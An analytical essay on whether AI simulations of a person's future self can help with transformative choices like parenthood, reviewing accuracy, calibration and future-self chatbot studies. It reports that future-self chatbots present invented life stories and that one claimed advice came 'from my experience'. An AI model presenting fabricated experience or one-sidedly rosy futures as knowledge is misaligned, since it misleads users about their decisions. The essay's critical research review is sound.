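
Narrowing the reference class is also more useful than Villiger's "merely" suggests. Paul allowed that the report of an exact physical duplicate could give someone the values they need. The duplicate is another person reporting her own value, which is useful because she is so similar. Narrowing a class of parents also makes them more similar to the person choosing, but the data soon run out. Twenty yes-or-no questions divide people into 1,048,576 groups. If a million parents answered them, there would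 be fewer than one parent per group on average. To predict anything about a woman with a particular set of answers, the AI would have to rely on broader rules, like the one about baby videos, which may not hold for her.

Villiger thinks the user would remain cut off from the transformed self even if the predictions were accurate. He is right, but the same would be true if the user had somehow made the same accurate forecast alone, so this is no objection to using other people's data. His better point is that we cannot learn from such a prediction why we would value the outcome. That matters to anyone who, like the woman in Paul's reply, wants her sacrifices to make sense to her.

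By assuming that users know how accurate the AI is, he also leaves out a practical reason to care about sources. Real users often wouldn't know this, so they would have to judge a prediction by the information it was based on. A woman who learned that her forecast depended mainly on her viewing habits could discount it if she had watched the videos only to entertain her niece.

### A parent of which child?

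Paul uses the term "metaphysical alienation" for being cut off from the changed person one would become. Villiger considers whether a personal simulation could reduce this alienation. Developers would make a digital twin of the user, have it "become a parent" and alter it to represent the resulting changes in values. The user could then talk to this "digital twin plus parenthood" and might get to know the person they would become.

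In a footnote, he objects that the change also depends on which child one has. A man who hates noise and loves chess might become a more patient version of himself with a quiet daughter who learns the game at five. With a son who cannot sit still, he might spend his weekends at football matches and come to enjoy them. With a seriously ill child, he might become an expert on hospitals. No amount of data about the man could show which of these fathers he would be.

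An expected-value calculation is still possible. If the first two lives were each 45% likely and worth 25 and 15 to him, and the third were 10% likely and worth −10, the expected value of having a child would be 17. A digital life model could vary the child from run to run, along with other circumstances. But differences between children limit how much it helps to personalise the model to the parent. Suppose differences between parents and differences between children are independent, and each account for half of the variance in how much people value parenthood. A perfect model of the parent would then remove half of the variance, which would reduce the typical error by only about 29%.

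Villiger's footnote raises a more serious problem for the idea of getting to know one's future self. A simulated father who talks fondly about his chess-playing daughter is describing a child who will almost certainly never exist, and she has partly shaped who he is. The user could talk to several simulated fathers with different children, which would at least show him how varied the possibilities are, but he still would not have met the father he would become.

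### Why not ask a real parent?

Villiger doubts that a simulation would be the best source to consult, even if it could represent a parent well. It mimics the user's transformed self but has not brought up a child. He sees no reason why talking to it should reduce alienation more than talking to a real parent who was similar to the user before having children.

A parent in similar circumstances may be hard to find. A 41-year-old deaf woman who wants to adopt alone may not know anyone who has done so, and a stranger who has may not want to spend an evening answering personal questions. A real parent can describe only one life, which may have gone unusually well or badly, whereas a digital life model could present several, including unhappy ones.

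The best answer, though, relies on the user's memories. A friend may tell him that the first months felt like jet lag, but she does not know which of his experiences they resemble. A program with access to his diary could remind him of the fortnight after his father's operation, when he slept on a hospital chair and was surprised that he did not resent it.

However, the program can do this without impersonating anyone. Marchegiani proposes that, instead of a P4, hospitals use a system that searches a patient's messages and quotes relevant passages with their dates and sources. A would-be parent could use the same method to find real parents' accounts, then to find the passages in his own diary that those accounts bring to mind, and he could check both. Adding a simulated future self might hold his attention better, but he would find it harder to tell whether a detail came from real parents,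 his diary or neither.

### Twins, simulations and actors

The name people give such a system may affect how far they trust it. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) traces the term "digital twin" to engineering, where it means a virtual model of a physical system that is continuously updated with data. A car's dashboard display is a digital twin in this sense because it changes with the sensor readings, but a three-dimensional model of the car that never changes is not, however exact it is.

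They distinguish three meanings the label could have when applied to a person. On a behaviourist reading, the twin's answers need only closely resemble those the person would give. A representational reading also requires the twin to have access to the facts, memories and experiences that shaped the person, and to act consistently as one agent in every part of life. A model trained only on the philosopher Derek Parfit's books would fail this test because it would have no access to his friendships or his passion for photography. It might output that he liked taking photographs, but only because many people do, which would be the wrong reason. On a phenomenal reading, the twin must also have conscious experiences like the person's.

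Annoni and colleagues argue that current systems fail even on the behaviourist reading. In one experiment they discuss, experts on the philosopher Daniel Dennett and readers of a philosophy blog could often pick out his real answers from those of a model trained on his writings. They add that people change while a trained model stays the same, so it is unclear which version of a person the model should match.

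The label fits a simulated future self even less well. Engineers can correct the twin of a turbine with readings from the turbine. Developers could update a model of the user in a similar way, but they have no readings from the parent the user might become, and they will never have any if the user stays childless.

Other names have problems too. The researchers who coined "AI SIM" thought that "twin" suggested a closely related but different person, whereas the aim is to simulate the same person. Annoni and colleagues reply that current systems do not resemble a person even as closely as a twin would, and that "simulation of a mind" also promises too much. Usage remains unsettled. Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns My AI Twin?*, call such systems "intimate extensions of the individual", although two of them, Porsdam Mann and Earp, helped to coin "AI SIM". Hurshman, Voinea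 and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, prefer "digital duplicates". Jurčys, Fenwick and Minssen, in *From AI SIM to AI Twinning*, place the systems on a spectrum from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication.

One alternative Annoni and colleagues discuss is "role-playing system", which compares the model to an actor. This seems the most helpful comparison for a would-be parent. An actor with no children can play a mother convincingly if she has studied real mothers closely. Someone in the audience may learn something about motherhood from her performance, but they wouldn't mistake her for their own future self.

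## How accurately AI predicts an individual, and how sure it should sound

Researchers have tested simulations of individuals by comparing them with the people they imitate. The best-known test is reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used an AI interviewer to question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model, told it to answer as that person, and compared its answers with the person's own on the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about politics, religion, family and work. People do not always give the same answers twice, so the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later.

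The first version of the study reported that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants' own second answers. This figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers, but Register and colleagues cite it as "85% accuracy" when they argue that digital life models may be feasible. A November 2026 revision, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, reports both rates. Simulations given the interviews chose the participant's answer 69.4% of the time, and participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, a ratio of 87%. But predicting the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time, a ratio of 75% without any information about the person.

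The rest of the score does reflect differences between individuals. Accuracy rose to 72.8% when the model also had the person's answers to other survey questions. On questions with ordered answers, the correlation between the participants and these simulations was 0.64, compared with 0.76 between the participants' two sets of answers. (A correlation of 0 would mean the simulations didn't indicate who would give higher answers, and 1 would mean they predicted the differences perfectly.) The simulations did worse in five economic games played for real money. Their average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone.

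### Predicting people in general and predicting one person

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, the paper that the Scimex report summarised. For each of 1,784 people, they gave a model the person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then put new questions to both the model and the people, such as how likely they would be to share a certain article or apply for a certain job. The 19 studies covered 164 outcomes.

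On average, the digital twins scored 74.8% for closeness to the person's answer. A model given only 14 demographic facts about the person scored 74.6%, one given no information about the person scored 73.4%, and random answers scored 62.9%. The score therefore mostly reflects how people in general answer. Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers on each outcome, which measures how well the twins capture differences between individuals. It averaged 0.20 for the full twins and 0.145 for those given only demographic facts.

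Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separate these two achievements by splitting each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's departure from it, such as how much more than average someone likes jazz. In four datasets, including the one from Peng and colleagues, the models' predictions accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variance in these departures. Predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than the models' predictions in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison favours the average because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which most of the models didn't have. It is still the right comparison for a would-be parent, since surveys of parents already exist.

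The models missed stable differences between people, not just passing moods. In one dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variance in their departures from the average was stable. The model accounted for about 5%. In the data from Peng and colleagues, newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personality questionnaires, where a low average error often came from predictions close to the population average. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

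Park and colleagues' newer model may explain some of their much better results, but the questions probably matter too. Ahn and colleagues found that their model did far better on ten questions about support for policies than on 29 others, although people's stable departures were about as large in both sets. Much of the General Social Survey concerns political and social attitudes, and Park and colleagues' simulations had the person's views on related matters. By their count, the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. A simulation seems to work best when the person has already said something close to the answer, but a childless person who has said plenty about children has still said nothing from the position of a parent.

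### What a correlation leaves uncertain

A correlation of 0.5 may sound as if it removes half the uncertainty, but it removes much less. If forecasts and outcomes have a correlation of *r*, the forecasts account for a share *r*² of the variance in the outcomes. The rest is 1 − *r*², and taking its square root converts it back into the units of the original scale:

remaining spread = original spread × √(1 − *r*²)

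Suppose new parents rate their satisfaction at 7 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far ratings typically lie from the average) of 2. About two-thirds of parents then fall between 5 and 9. Now suppose a simulation places one woman a standard deviation above the average parent. What she should conclude depends on how well such forecasts have predicted other people's ratings, as the table shows for bell-shaped ratings:

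| Correlation | Spread that remains | Best estimate for her | Range for two-thirds of people with this forecast | Chance that she is above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 7.4 | 5.4 to 9.4 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 8.0 | 6.3 to 9.7 | 72% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 8.6 | 7.4 to 9.8 | 91% |

At a correlation of 0.2, the average in the digital-twin study, the program should sound barely surer than a survey of parents. Its record is far too weak to justify describing her future as a 9 out of 10. Even the correlation of 0.64 that Park and colleagues report would leave 77% of the spread in outcomes. A weak forecast may still be enough when the choice isn't close. For example, if she has good reason to think that her life without children would be a 3, every row of the table favours having a child.

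### Predicting what happens to people

Other researchers have tried to predict events and circumstances years ahead, which is closer to what a digital life model would have to do. In 2017 the Fragile Families Challenge invited researchers to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds, such as their school grades and whether their household had suffered material hardship. The data came from repeated interviews with more than 4,200 families since the children's birth. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), all 160 submitted models performed poorly. The results, published in 2020, became a standard warning about such forecasts. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) puts the best models' *R*², the share of variance they predicted, at around 0.2 for several outcomes. At that level, the standard deviation of the prediction errors is still about 89% of the standard deviation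 of the outcomes themselves.

Better software has not improved prediction much. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 for the same families, using data collected up to age nine. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median *R*² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. Its *R*² was typically only 0.01 higher than that of a model that used a single fact about the family. These were conventional statistical models, so language models might do better.

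In a Dutch competition, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*). The best model based on survey data identified 66% of the people who did, and 91% of those it picked out had a child. Together, these figures give an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. A simple model that used only people's stated intentions scored 0.64. With government records on millions of people instead of the survey, the best score was 0.59, and a language model trained on written versions of those records scored 0.57.

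Chance accounts for part of the shortfall. Sivak and colleagues simulated conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure, and estimated that even a model given everyone's age, partnership and firm intentions could score only 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey data. People's stated intentions were the most useful single piece of information. Someone still deciding whether to have a child has no settled intention to state, and a prediction that they will have one would not tell them whether they would be glad they did.

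Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) had more success in *LifeSentence* with a language model trained on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans. Given part of a person's history, the model correctly predicted the next recorded event, such as a marriage or a new job, 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method. The gain was larger when the prediction also had to get the person's age right, at 35.3% against 15.0%.

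The model also reproduced the fall in women's average income after a birth and in average life satisfaction after a diagnosis. These are results about groups, and a model could get them right while wrongly predicting which mothers would lose the most income or which patients' life satisfaction would recover. Liu and colleagues add that the model produces a single future for each person without a reliable measure of uncertainty, and say that this must change before anyone applies it to individuals.

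### When stated confidence matches accuracy

A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its forecasts come true, so about 70% of the outcomes it gives a 70% chance happen. Register and colleagues compare a digital life model's forecasts with weather forecasts, which we can judge only over many days. One unhappy parent would not disprove a forecast of an 80% chance of happiness, but if 40% of the people who received that forecast turned out unhappy, the model would be overconfident. Such errors can reverse a decision, as happened in the earlier example of 400 simulated lives when the chance of misery was 30% instead of 15%.

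In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) tested how well two small language models could predict whether a reader of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given that reader's earlier reactions. The larger model was right 54% of the time, but the probabilities it gave its predictions averaged about 74%. They were almost as high when it was wrong (72%) as when it was right (75%). A simple rule based on how often the reader had liked comments before was right 59% of the time. The larger model was more accurate than the smaller one but worse calibrated, so comparing them on accuracy alone would have been misleading.

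Further training on other readers' reactions raised the larger model's accuracy to 76% and cut the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 20 percentage points to less than one. The training used more than 57,000 examples in which the researchers knew how the reader had reacted. To do the same for parenthood, a developer would need many people's records from before a birth and what those people said years later.

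Park and colleagues got better results from Claude Opus 5.5 without such training. They asked the model how likely each of 200 participants was to choose each answer, and its stated probabilities were well calibrated, even when they gave it only basic demographic facts. But those demographic forecasts had squared errors only 3% smaller than forecasts that gave everyone the sample's overall percentages. With interviews and survey answers, the squared errors were 28% smaller.

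Calibration alone does not make a forecast informative about a person. If 80% of parents are pleased, a program that gives every user an 80% chance of being pleased is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish one user from another. To be personal, its forecasts must give some people higher chances than others and still match how often each group is pleased. The two studies covered reactions to news comments and answers to a survey, and neither tested this across a major change in someone's life.

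### People's errors about their own feelings

An imperfect simulation can still be useful, because people also misjudge how they will feel. Psychologists call people's predictions of their own feelings affective forecasts, and much of the research on them concerns the impact bias, the tendency to expect feelings to be stronger and last longer than they do. According to *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, people have overestimated how nervous they would be when running a race and how bad they would feel if their candidate lost an election. The article also cites studies in which people underestimated their feelings or predicted them accurately.

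Some of the bias may come from the questionnaires. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* reports an argument by Levine and colleagues that people predict their feelings about an event fairly well, and that researchers exaggerate the error by asking about feelings in general. For example, a voter may correctly predict that she will be miserable about a defeat. If a researcher later asks how she feels in general while she is at lunch with friends, she may say she feels fine, and her accurate forecast will look wrong.

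The same paper combines earlier studies to compare forecasts of transformative experiences with forecasts of other experiences, and uses the result to argue that Paul is wrong about how well people can model transformative experiences in advance. This challenges her more directly than studies of races and elections do. But a forecast of how someone will feel does not cover everything she means by subjective value. Many tests also concern narrow and often rare events such as election results (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026, *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*), whereas parenthood consists largely of ordinary days.

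The impact bias does not guarantee that a simulation will predict people's satisfaction better than they do. Suppose three people forecast their satisfaction at 9, 7 and 5, and later report 7, 5 and 3. Each was wrong by 2 points. A program that forecast 5 for all three would have a smaller average error, about 1.3 points. But the people's own forecasts put them in the right order, and subtracting 2 from each would make all three correct, which no single adjustment could do for the program's identical forecasts. An AI that corrected people's forecasts for known biases might therefore be more useful than one that replaced them.

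### A copy of someone who has not yet changed

People can forget some of their answers in two weeks, but most won't change their values in that time, so the second survey by Park and colleagues is a good benchmark for how well an AI copies someone. Park and colleagues also see signs of little true change over the two weeks. But a would-be parent is asking about a future self whose values may have changed a good deal.

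Suppose there is a perfect copy of a woman as she is today. Two years after she has a child, she answers 100 questions about what matters to her, and 90 of her answers are the same as before. The copy has not changed, so it scores 90%, but it is right only on the questions for which she needed no forecast. It gets the other ten wrong, and these may include how much she wants a promotion and how she feels about leaving the city.

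Studies of life outcomes have the same weakness. Cantrell and colleagues found that some of the most predictable outcomes were a teenager's height, the parents' marriage and household income, which tend to persist. *Predictability of Complex Systems* describes a similar illusion in forecasts of scientists' careers. The h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work, is cumulative, so a high score today largely guarantees a high one later. A model can predict it well without insight into the scientist's future work.

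AI may still be able to predict how people change. A model can learn typical changes from people who have already been through them, as LifeSentence did with mothers' incomes. We don't yet know whether a model can tell which people will change more than average, or in an unusual direction, and the tests of personal simulations described here did not measure this.

### Testing forecasts across a change

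A suitable test would record forecasts before a birth, a migration or a diagnosis and compare them with what people reported years later. For parenthood, researchers would recruit childless people who might soon have a child. Each person would predict how satisfied they would be two and five years after the birth, how much they would then care about their work, partner and free time, and whether they would make the same choice again. A simulation of that person would predict their answers to the same questions and give a probability for each prediction.

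As baseline forecasts, the researchers would also use the average answer of existing parents and the answers of one parent who closely resembled the participant before having children. Because seeing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, they would keep all the forecasts sealed until the end.

*Parents’ life satisfaction prior to and following preterm birth* compares parents' satisfaction two years before a birth with their satisfaction at later points. Among mothers of babies born at term, average satisfaction rose between two years before the birth and six months after it, and about 70% of that rise had already happened by six months before the birth. Researchers should therefore record the forecasts before conception, because they would miss much of the change if they recruited women who were already pregnant.

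They would also need a comparison group. *Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being?* compared people who had had a child with matched people who had not. Life satisfaction fell between 2018 and 2019, but not by significantly different amounts in the two groups. Without the matched group, the fall could easily have been mistaken for an effect of having a child. Those with a new child were more satisfied overall, but the difference accounted for only about 0.6% of the variance, so knowing someone's group would barely help predict how satisfied that person was.

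Such a test would be large but possible. With 500 births, researchers could easily distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.5. In the Dutch survey, 22% of the people whose outcomes were known had a child within three years, so reaching 500 births would take about 2,300 participants who stayed to the end. Researchers would have to recruit many more, because the Dutch researchers had outcomes for only 1,382 of the 6,877 people in their sample.

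But the 500 parents would not be a random sample, because people who expected to be miserable as parents would more often stay childless, and nobody could check whether those people were right. This is less of a problem for diagnoses, because people do not choose them. For migration, researchers could study countries that allocate visas by lottery, since people who lose the draw wanted to move as much as those who win.

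Besides average error, the researchers should check whether the simulation ranked people correctly, whether its probabilities were calibrated, and whether it predicted how each person's answers had changed. Change is the hardest to measure because it combines the noise in two answers. If an answer typically varies by 1 point from week to week for no lasting reason, the difference between two answers varies by about 1.4 points (√2). Researchers could reduce this noise by asking each question several times before the birth and several times after.

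By the time the five-year results came in, the model would be obsolete. A quicker version could use long-running surveys like the German one used in LifeSentence, which asks people every year how satisfied they are with their lives. Researchers could give a current model someone's records up to two years before a birth and score its forecast against the person's answers afterwards. They could have results within months, but could compare the model with people's own forecasts only if the survey had asked for them at the time.

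## Conversations with a simulated future self

Researchers have already let people talk to simulated future selves without first running tests like these. Their experiments mostly measure how close people feel to their later selves. A few also measure decisions, but none compares the simulated life with one that somebody went on to lead.

Before language models existed, psychologists were already using questionnaires to measure future self-continuity, which is how similar and connected a person feels to their later self. Many versions also cover how vividly the person can picture that self and how much they like it. People with high scores tend to save more money and get better grades. Older ways of raising the score include writing letters to one's future self and viewing digitally aged pictures of oneself.

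### Inventing a memory

*Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for most later systems. Users aged 18 to 30 answer questions about their lives so far, including a low point, a turning point and something they are proud of. They then describe the career, finances, family and daily life they would like to have at 60. They also upload a photograph, and an image-editing program adds wrinkles and white hair.

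A language model, GPT-3.5, turns the answers into what the designers call a "future memory", an invented life story told from the age of 60. The prompt puts the user's present hopes in the past tense and describes the user as successful in their career. In the designers' example, someone hopes to teach biology at a high school in Boston, and in the story the retired teacher remembers a struggling student who finally passed and a class trip to a nature preserve. The user then chats with the model, which draws on these stories and uses phrases such as "when I was your age". Its profile picture is the aged portrait. The opening messages do mention that the future may turn out differently.

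Newer versions are more lifelike. *Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the earlier project of the same name, cloned the user's voice from a short recording and animated the aged portrait so its lips moved with the speech. *Letters from Future Self* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) looked only three years ahead and gave the model the results of personality and values questionnaires. It told the model to "use your best guesses and imagination" if a user raised something the profile did not cover.

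A future self of this kind therefore combines what the user has told the system with what the language model adds to make a plausible story. It is much simpler than the digital life model that Register and colleagues propose. It does not forecast how likely a life is or how the user's values would change, and it gives the user one story for each option instead of a range.

### Do people feel closer to their future selves?

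Pataranutaporn and colleagues randomly assigned people to four groups, and 344 remained after exclusions. In one group, 73 people filled in the life questionnaire and chatted with their simulated future self for 10 to 30 minutes. Another 76 filled in the questionnaire but did not chat, 103 talked to an ordinary chatbot, and 92 only completed the surveys before and after.

On seven-point scales, anxiety fell by an average of 0.68 in the future-self group and 0.12 in the group that used the ordinary chatbot, a difference just short of statistical significance. It rose by 0.21 in the group that only took the surveys. Future self-continuity rose by 0.42 in the future-self group, by 0.22 in the survey-only group, and hardly at all in the other two groups.

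Within that score, vividness rose by 0.47 with the chat and by 0.33 with the questionnaire alone, so writing about the future may account for much of that gain. The feeling of similarity rose by 0.58 with the chat but only 0.13 with the questionnaire. Optimism, self-esteem, insight and attention to future consequences did not improve significantly more in the future-self group than in the other groups.

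Albrecht and colleagues divided 92 people into four groups of 23. Each person spent seven to ten minutes talking with a future self in text, a future self with a cloned voice, a future self shown as a talking avatar, or a neutral-voiced chatbot that did not represent them. Adjusted for starting scores, vividness ended 1.08 points higher with the avatar than with the neutral chatbot, 0.88 higher with the voice and 0.86 higher with text. Overall continuity was also higher in all three future-self groups, but the feeling of similarity was not. The earlier experiment had found its clearest gain in similarity, so the two experiments had conflicting results about what such conversations change. The three future-self formats did not differ reliably from one another, though groups of 23 could easily be too small to detect a modest difference.

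People who found the conversation more persuasive also gained more continuity (a correlation of 0.39, or about 15% of the variance). Both measures came from the same people's ratings, so those who enjoyed the conversation may have scored everything higher. In *Possible You*, Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues studied 209 people using a similar system for career exploration. They likewise found that the perceived authenticity of the simulated futures influenced how connected people felt to them.

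The gains may not last. Jeon and colleagues asked 36 young South Koreans exploring careers to write to themselves three years in the future. A third then wrote their own reply, a third received a letter from the model and a third chatted with it. Across all participants, average felt connection to their future selves rose from 5.19 to 5.69 out of 7, then fell to 5.33 a week later. Participants who received a letter from the model were more satisfied with the exercise than those who wrote their own, but the groups did not differ reliably in how connected they felt or how clear their career goals were. With only 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a fairly large difference.

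*Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality* (van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a larger trial that didn't use a language model. All 321 participants, who were Dutch students, set goals, and two-thirds also spent three weeks using an app or virtual reality to interact with a version of themselves ten years older. Those students soon pictured their future selves more vividly and felt more connected to them than the others did, by between a third and half of a standard deviation. Both measures had declined somewhat six months later, and the trial found no effect on impulsivity or academic performance.

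### The life-paths experiment

These studies gave each person a single future. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave people a different future self for each option in a real decision, which is much closer to what a would-be parent might want. The participants were 192 people in the United States aged 18 to 28. Each named an important decision they expected to face in the next year and were unsure about, gave two options, and said which one they were leaning towards. Education accounted for 37% of the decisions, careers for 26% and moving somewhere new for 17%. Only six were about relationships or family, including one between law school and starting a family.

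The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups:

- 37 controls thought the decision over in their usual way and clicked a button when they were ready to go on.
- 38 people talked to an avatar of themselves 30 years older, representing a life in which they had chosen A.
- 39 people talked to an avatar representing a life in which they had chosen B.
- 38 people talked to both avatars, in whichever order they liked.
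- 40 people talked to both and to a third avatar, representing an Option C that the system had generated.

For Option C, the language model suggested something related to both A and B, based on what they had in common and the person's answers about their life. Someone torn between medicine and engineering who loved teaching might meet themselves as a professor of bioengineering. The avatars had cloned voices, aged and animated faces, and suitable backgrounds, such as a clinic for the doctor. The conversations took seven to ten minutes in total, and everyone then stated their preference again.

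Of those who met both avatars, 34.2% switched between A and B, compared with 10.8% of controls. Of those who met three, 20.0% chose Option C, while 2.7% of controls chose something other than A or B. The single avatars had smaller effects. The table gives the number of people each percentage implies, the p-values the researchers reported from Fisher's exact test, and p-values recalculated from the implied numbers. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the avatars had no effect. A one-sided test counts only differences in the expected direction, while a two-sided test counts differences in either direction.

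| Outcome | Avatar group | Controls | Reported p | Recalculated, one-sided | Recalculated, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to A after meeting avatar A | 7 of 38 | 3 of 37 | 0.068 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Moved to B after meeting avatar B | 6 of 39 | 1 or 2 of 37 | 0.054 | 0.06 or 0.15 | 0.11 or 0.26 |
| Switched either way after meeting both | 13 of 38 | 4 of 37 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Chose C after meeting all three | 8 of 40 | 1 of 37 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.030 |

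The p-values for the two main results match one-sided tests. They stay below the usual threshold of 0.05 in two-sided tests, so the evidence that these avatars changed people's stated preferences is reasonable but not strong. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The true difference in switching between the two-avatar group and the controls could be from about 5 to 41 percentage points.

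The abstract describes the effects of single avatars as significant, but the reported p-values are above 0.05 and the recalculated ones are even higher. The paper also gives two figures, 5.3% and 2.7%, for the controls who moved to B. Four controls switched, three of them to A, so the lower figure is probably right. The data are compatible with one-sided avatars doubling the rate of switching, as the paper suggests, but also with their having no effect.

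In a separate regression analysis, all four avatar groups were more likely to switch than controls, with p-values from 0.013 to 0.052. But these estimates are hard to interpret because the analysis adjusted for how confident and decided people felt after the conversation, which the conversation itself could have changed.

On the psychological measures, the avatars did no better than thinking alone. Future self-continuity rose from 3.80 to 4.16 among controls and from 3.80 to 4.31 in the two-avatar group, and the changes did not differ reliably between any of the groups. The same was true of decisional conflict (how torn and uncertain people feel about a choice) and agency (their sense of control over what they do). UCLA Anderson Review's *As AI Advances, Tools to Connect to Your Future Self Grow More* suggests that seeing both futures appeared to help people weigh trade-offs. The experiment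 found that more people changed their minds, which many would also do if told to toss a coin, but it did not test whether they weighed the options better.

### Stories that turn out well

Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed the avatars' memories to show how each choice could work out well in achievements, everyday feelings and sense of purpose. According to Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, they left out bad outcomes because imagining a negative future can increase distress. That precaution is sensible in an exercise meant to reassure people, but it removes much of the information someone needs to compare two options.

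Suppose that a path is worth 20 to someone if it goes well and −20 if it goes badly. If the first path goes well 90% of the time and the second 50%, their expected values are:

First path: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−20) = 16

Second path: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−20) = 0

An avatar for each path would describe a life worth 20, and the two would seem equally attractive. This could explain some of the switching. People leaning towards A may already have had a hopeful picture of A, so an equally hopeful account of B would give them more new information. The philosopher Ruth Chang is developing a chatbot that, as Science News describes it, takes users through how their options might turn out for better or worse. That seems a better design for people who can tolerate hearing about the bad outcomes.

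It is also hard to tell what caused the switching, because the control group did not talk to anyone. The avatars' effect could come from the simulated future, from several minutes of conversation about the decision, or from spending longer on it. The decision scientist Simon van Baal told Science News that he would have liked the controls to talk to a living person. An ordinary chatbot, like the one in the 2024 experiment, would also have been a useful comparison.

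Conversation with a chatbot can unsettle people even when it isn't simulating their future self. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts from a trial in which people reflected on their careers over four days, either with a chatbot or by answering nearly identical questions in a written journal. In the larger of the two studies, those who used the chatbot ended slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful. The people whom the chatbot pressed most often to decide ended with the most doubt, but this is a correlation, and hesitant people may have prompted more such questions.

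The result for Option C needs even more caution because the controls never saw a specific third option and could only say whether they would choose some path they had not considered. We would expect more people to choose "bioengineering professor" when someone suggests it than when they have to think of it themselves. To find out whether the avatar added anything, researchers would need a group that received the same suggestion in a single written sentence. Also, eight of the 192 participants were leaning towards something other than A or B at the start. If any of them were in the three-avatar group, some of its choices of C may not have been changes of mind.

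Even so, suggesting options may be the most useful thing these systems do. A suggestion can be good even if the story that comes with it is inaccurate. The student who had never thought of teaching bioengineering can look up what such professors earn, talk to some of them and then drop the idea. Van Baal worries that people may choose an option because it is new and shiny, which is a good reason to present it without a simulated older self who has already succeeded at it.

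### A clearer picture of what?

Vividness, felt connection and knowledge are easy to confuse in these experiments. After talking to her simulated future self, a woman considering marine engineering might picture her future more vividly, including the workshop and the harbour outside. She may also feel that the woman in the workshop really is her, which is felt connection. But she has not learned whether she is likely to get such a job or enjoy it. She could learn more about both from a table of engineers' employment and job satisfaction, though it might not make her future any more vivid.

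The experiments measured vividness and felt connection, but none measured knowledge or checked whether the simulated lives were accurate. Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked participants how accurate and realistic the avatars seemed, but a 22-year-old cannot check a description of herself at 52. Albrecht and colleagues compared four language models before choosing one, using another model to grade their conversations with five simulated participants. The criteria included trust, persuasion, realism and likeness to a human, but not whether the life described was likely.

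Some users nonetheless treat a future self as a source of facts. One of Jeon and colleagues' participants asked how many years it would take to pass an exam and was told that two would probably be enough. Asked whether an internship or the exam should come first, the model recommended the exam, "from my experience". It had no such experience and no record of how similar candidates had done. In the first study reported in *Future Me, a Prospection-Based Chatbot to Promote Mental Well-Being in Youth* (Dechant, Lash and colleagues, 2025), 20 students exchanged text messages with a similar system. More than half of what they wrote concerned careers or education, including whether they had the skills to reach their goals.

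Feeling connected to a future self is most useful when people already know what would be good for that self but don't care enough about it. A 25-year-old knows that she will want money at 70, and an aged portrait of herself may help her act on that knowledge. But a person deciding whether to have a child may care a great deal about her future self and still not know which choice would be better for her.

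For transformative choices, a stronger feeling of similarity could be mistaken. Users of the 2024 system said their future self's values and beliefs seemed consistent with their own. Pataranutaporn and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversation can help people see that their core identities may last even if their lives change. But the designers built the future self from the user's present goals and told the model to signal continuity, so the resemblance is not evidence that the user's values will last. If parenthood would change what a woman cares about, a simulation of her as a mother that kept all her present priorities would make her future seem more familiar than it would be.

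Users describe low points and turning points in the questionnaires. This material could help them towards what Cath calls silver knowledge, but the systems use it mainly to make the invented biography coherent.

Researchers could check the stories without waiting 30 years. They could recruit people in their fifties who still have diaries, letters or application essays from their twenties, and generate future memories from those documents alone. Each participant could say how much of their story came true, and whether it was closer to their life than a story written for someone else of the same age and education. If a participant had a child at 30, researchers could compare the simulated parent's priorities with the participant's own.

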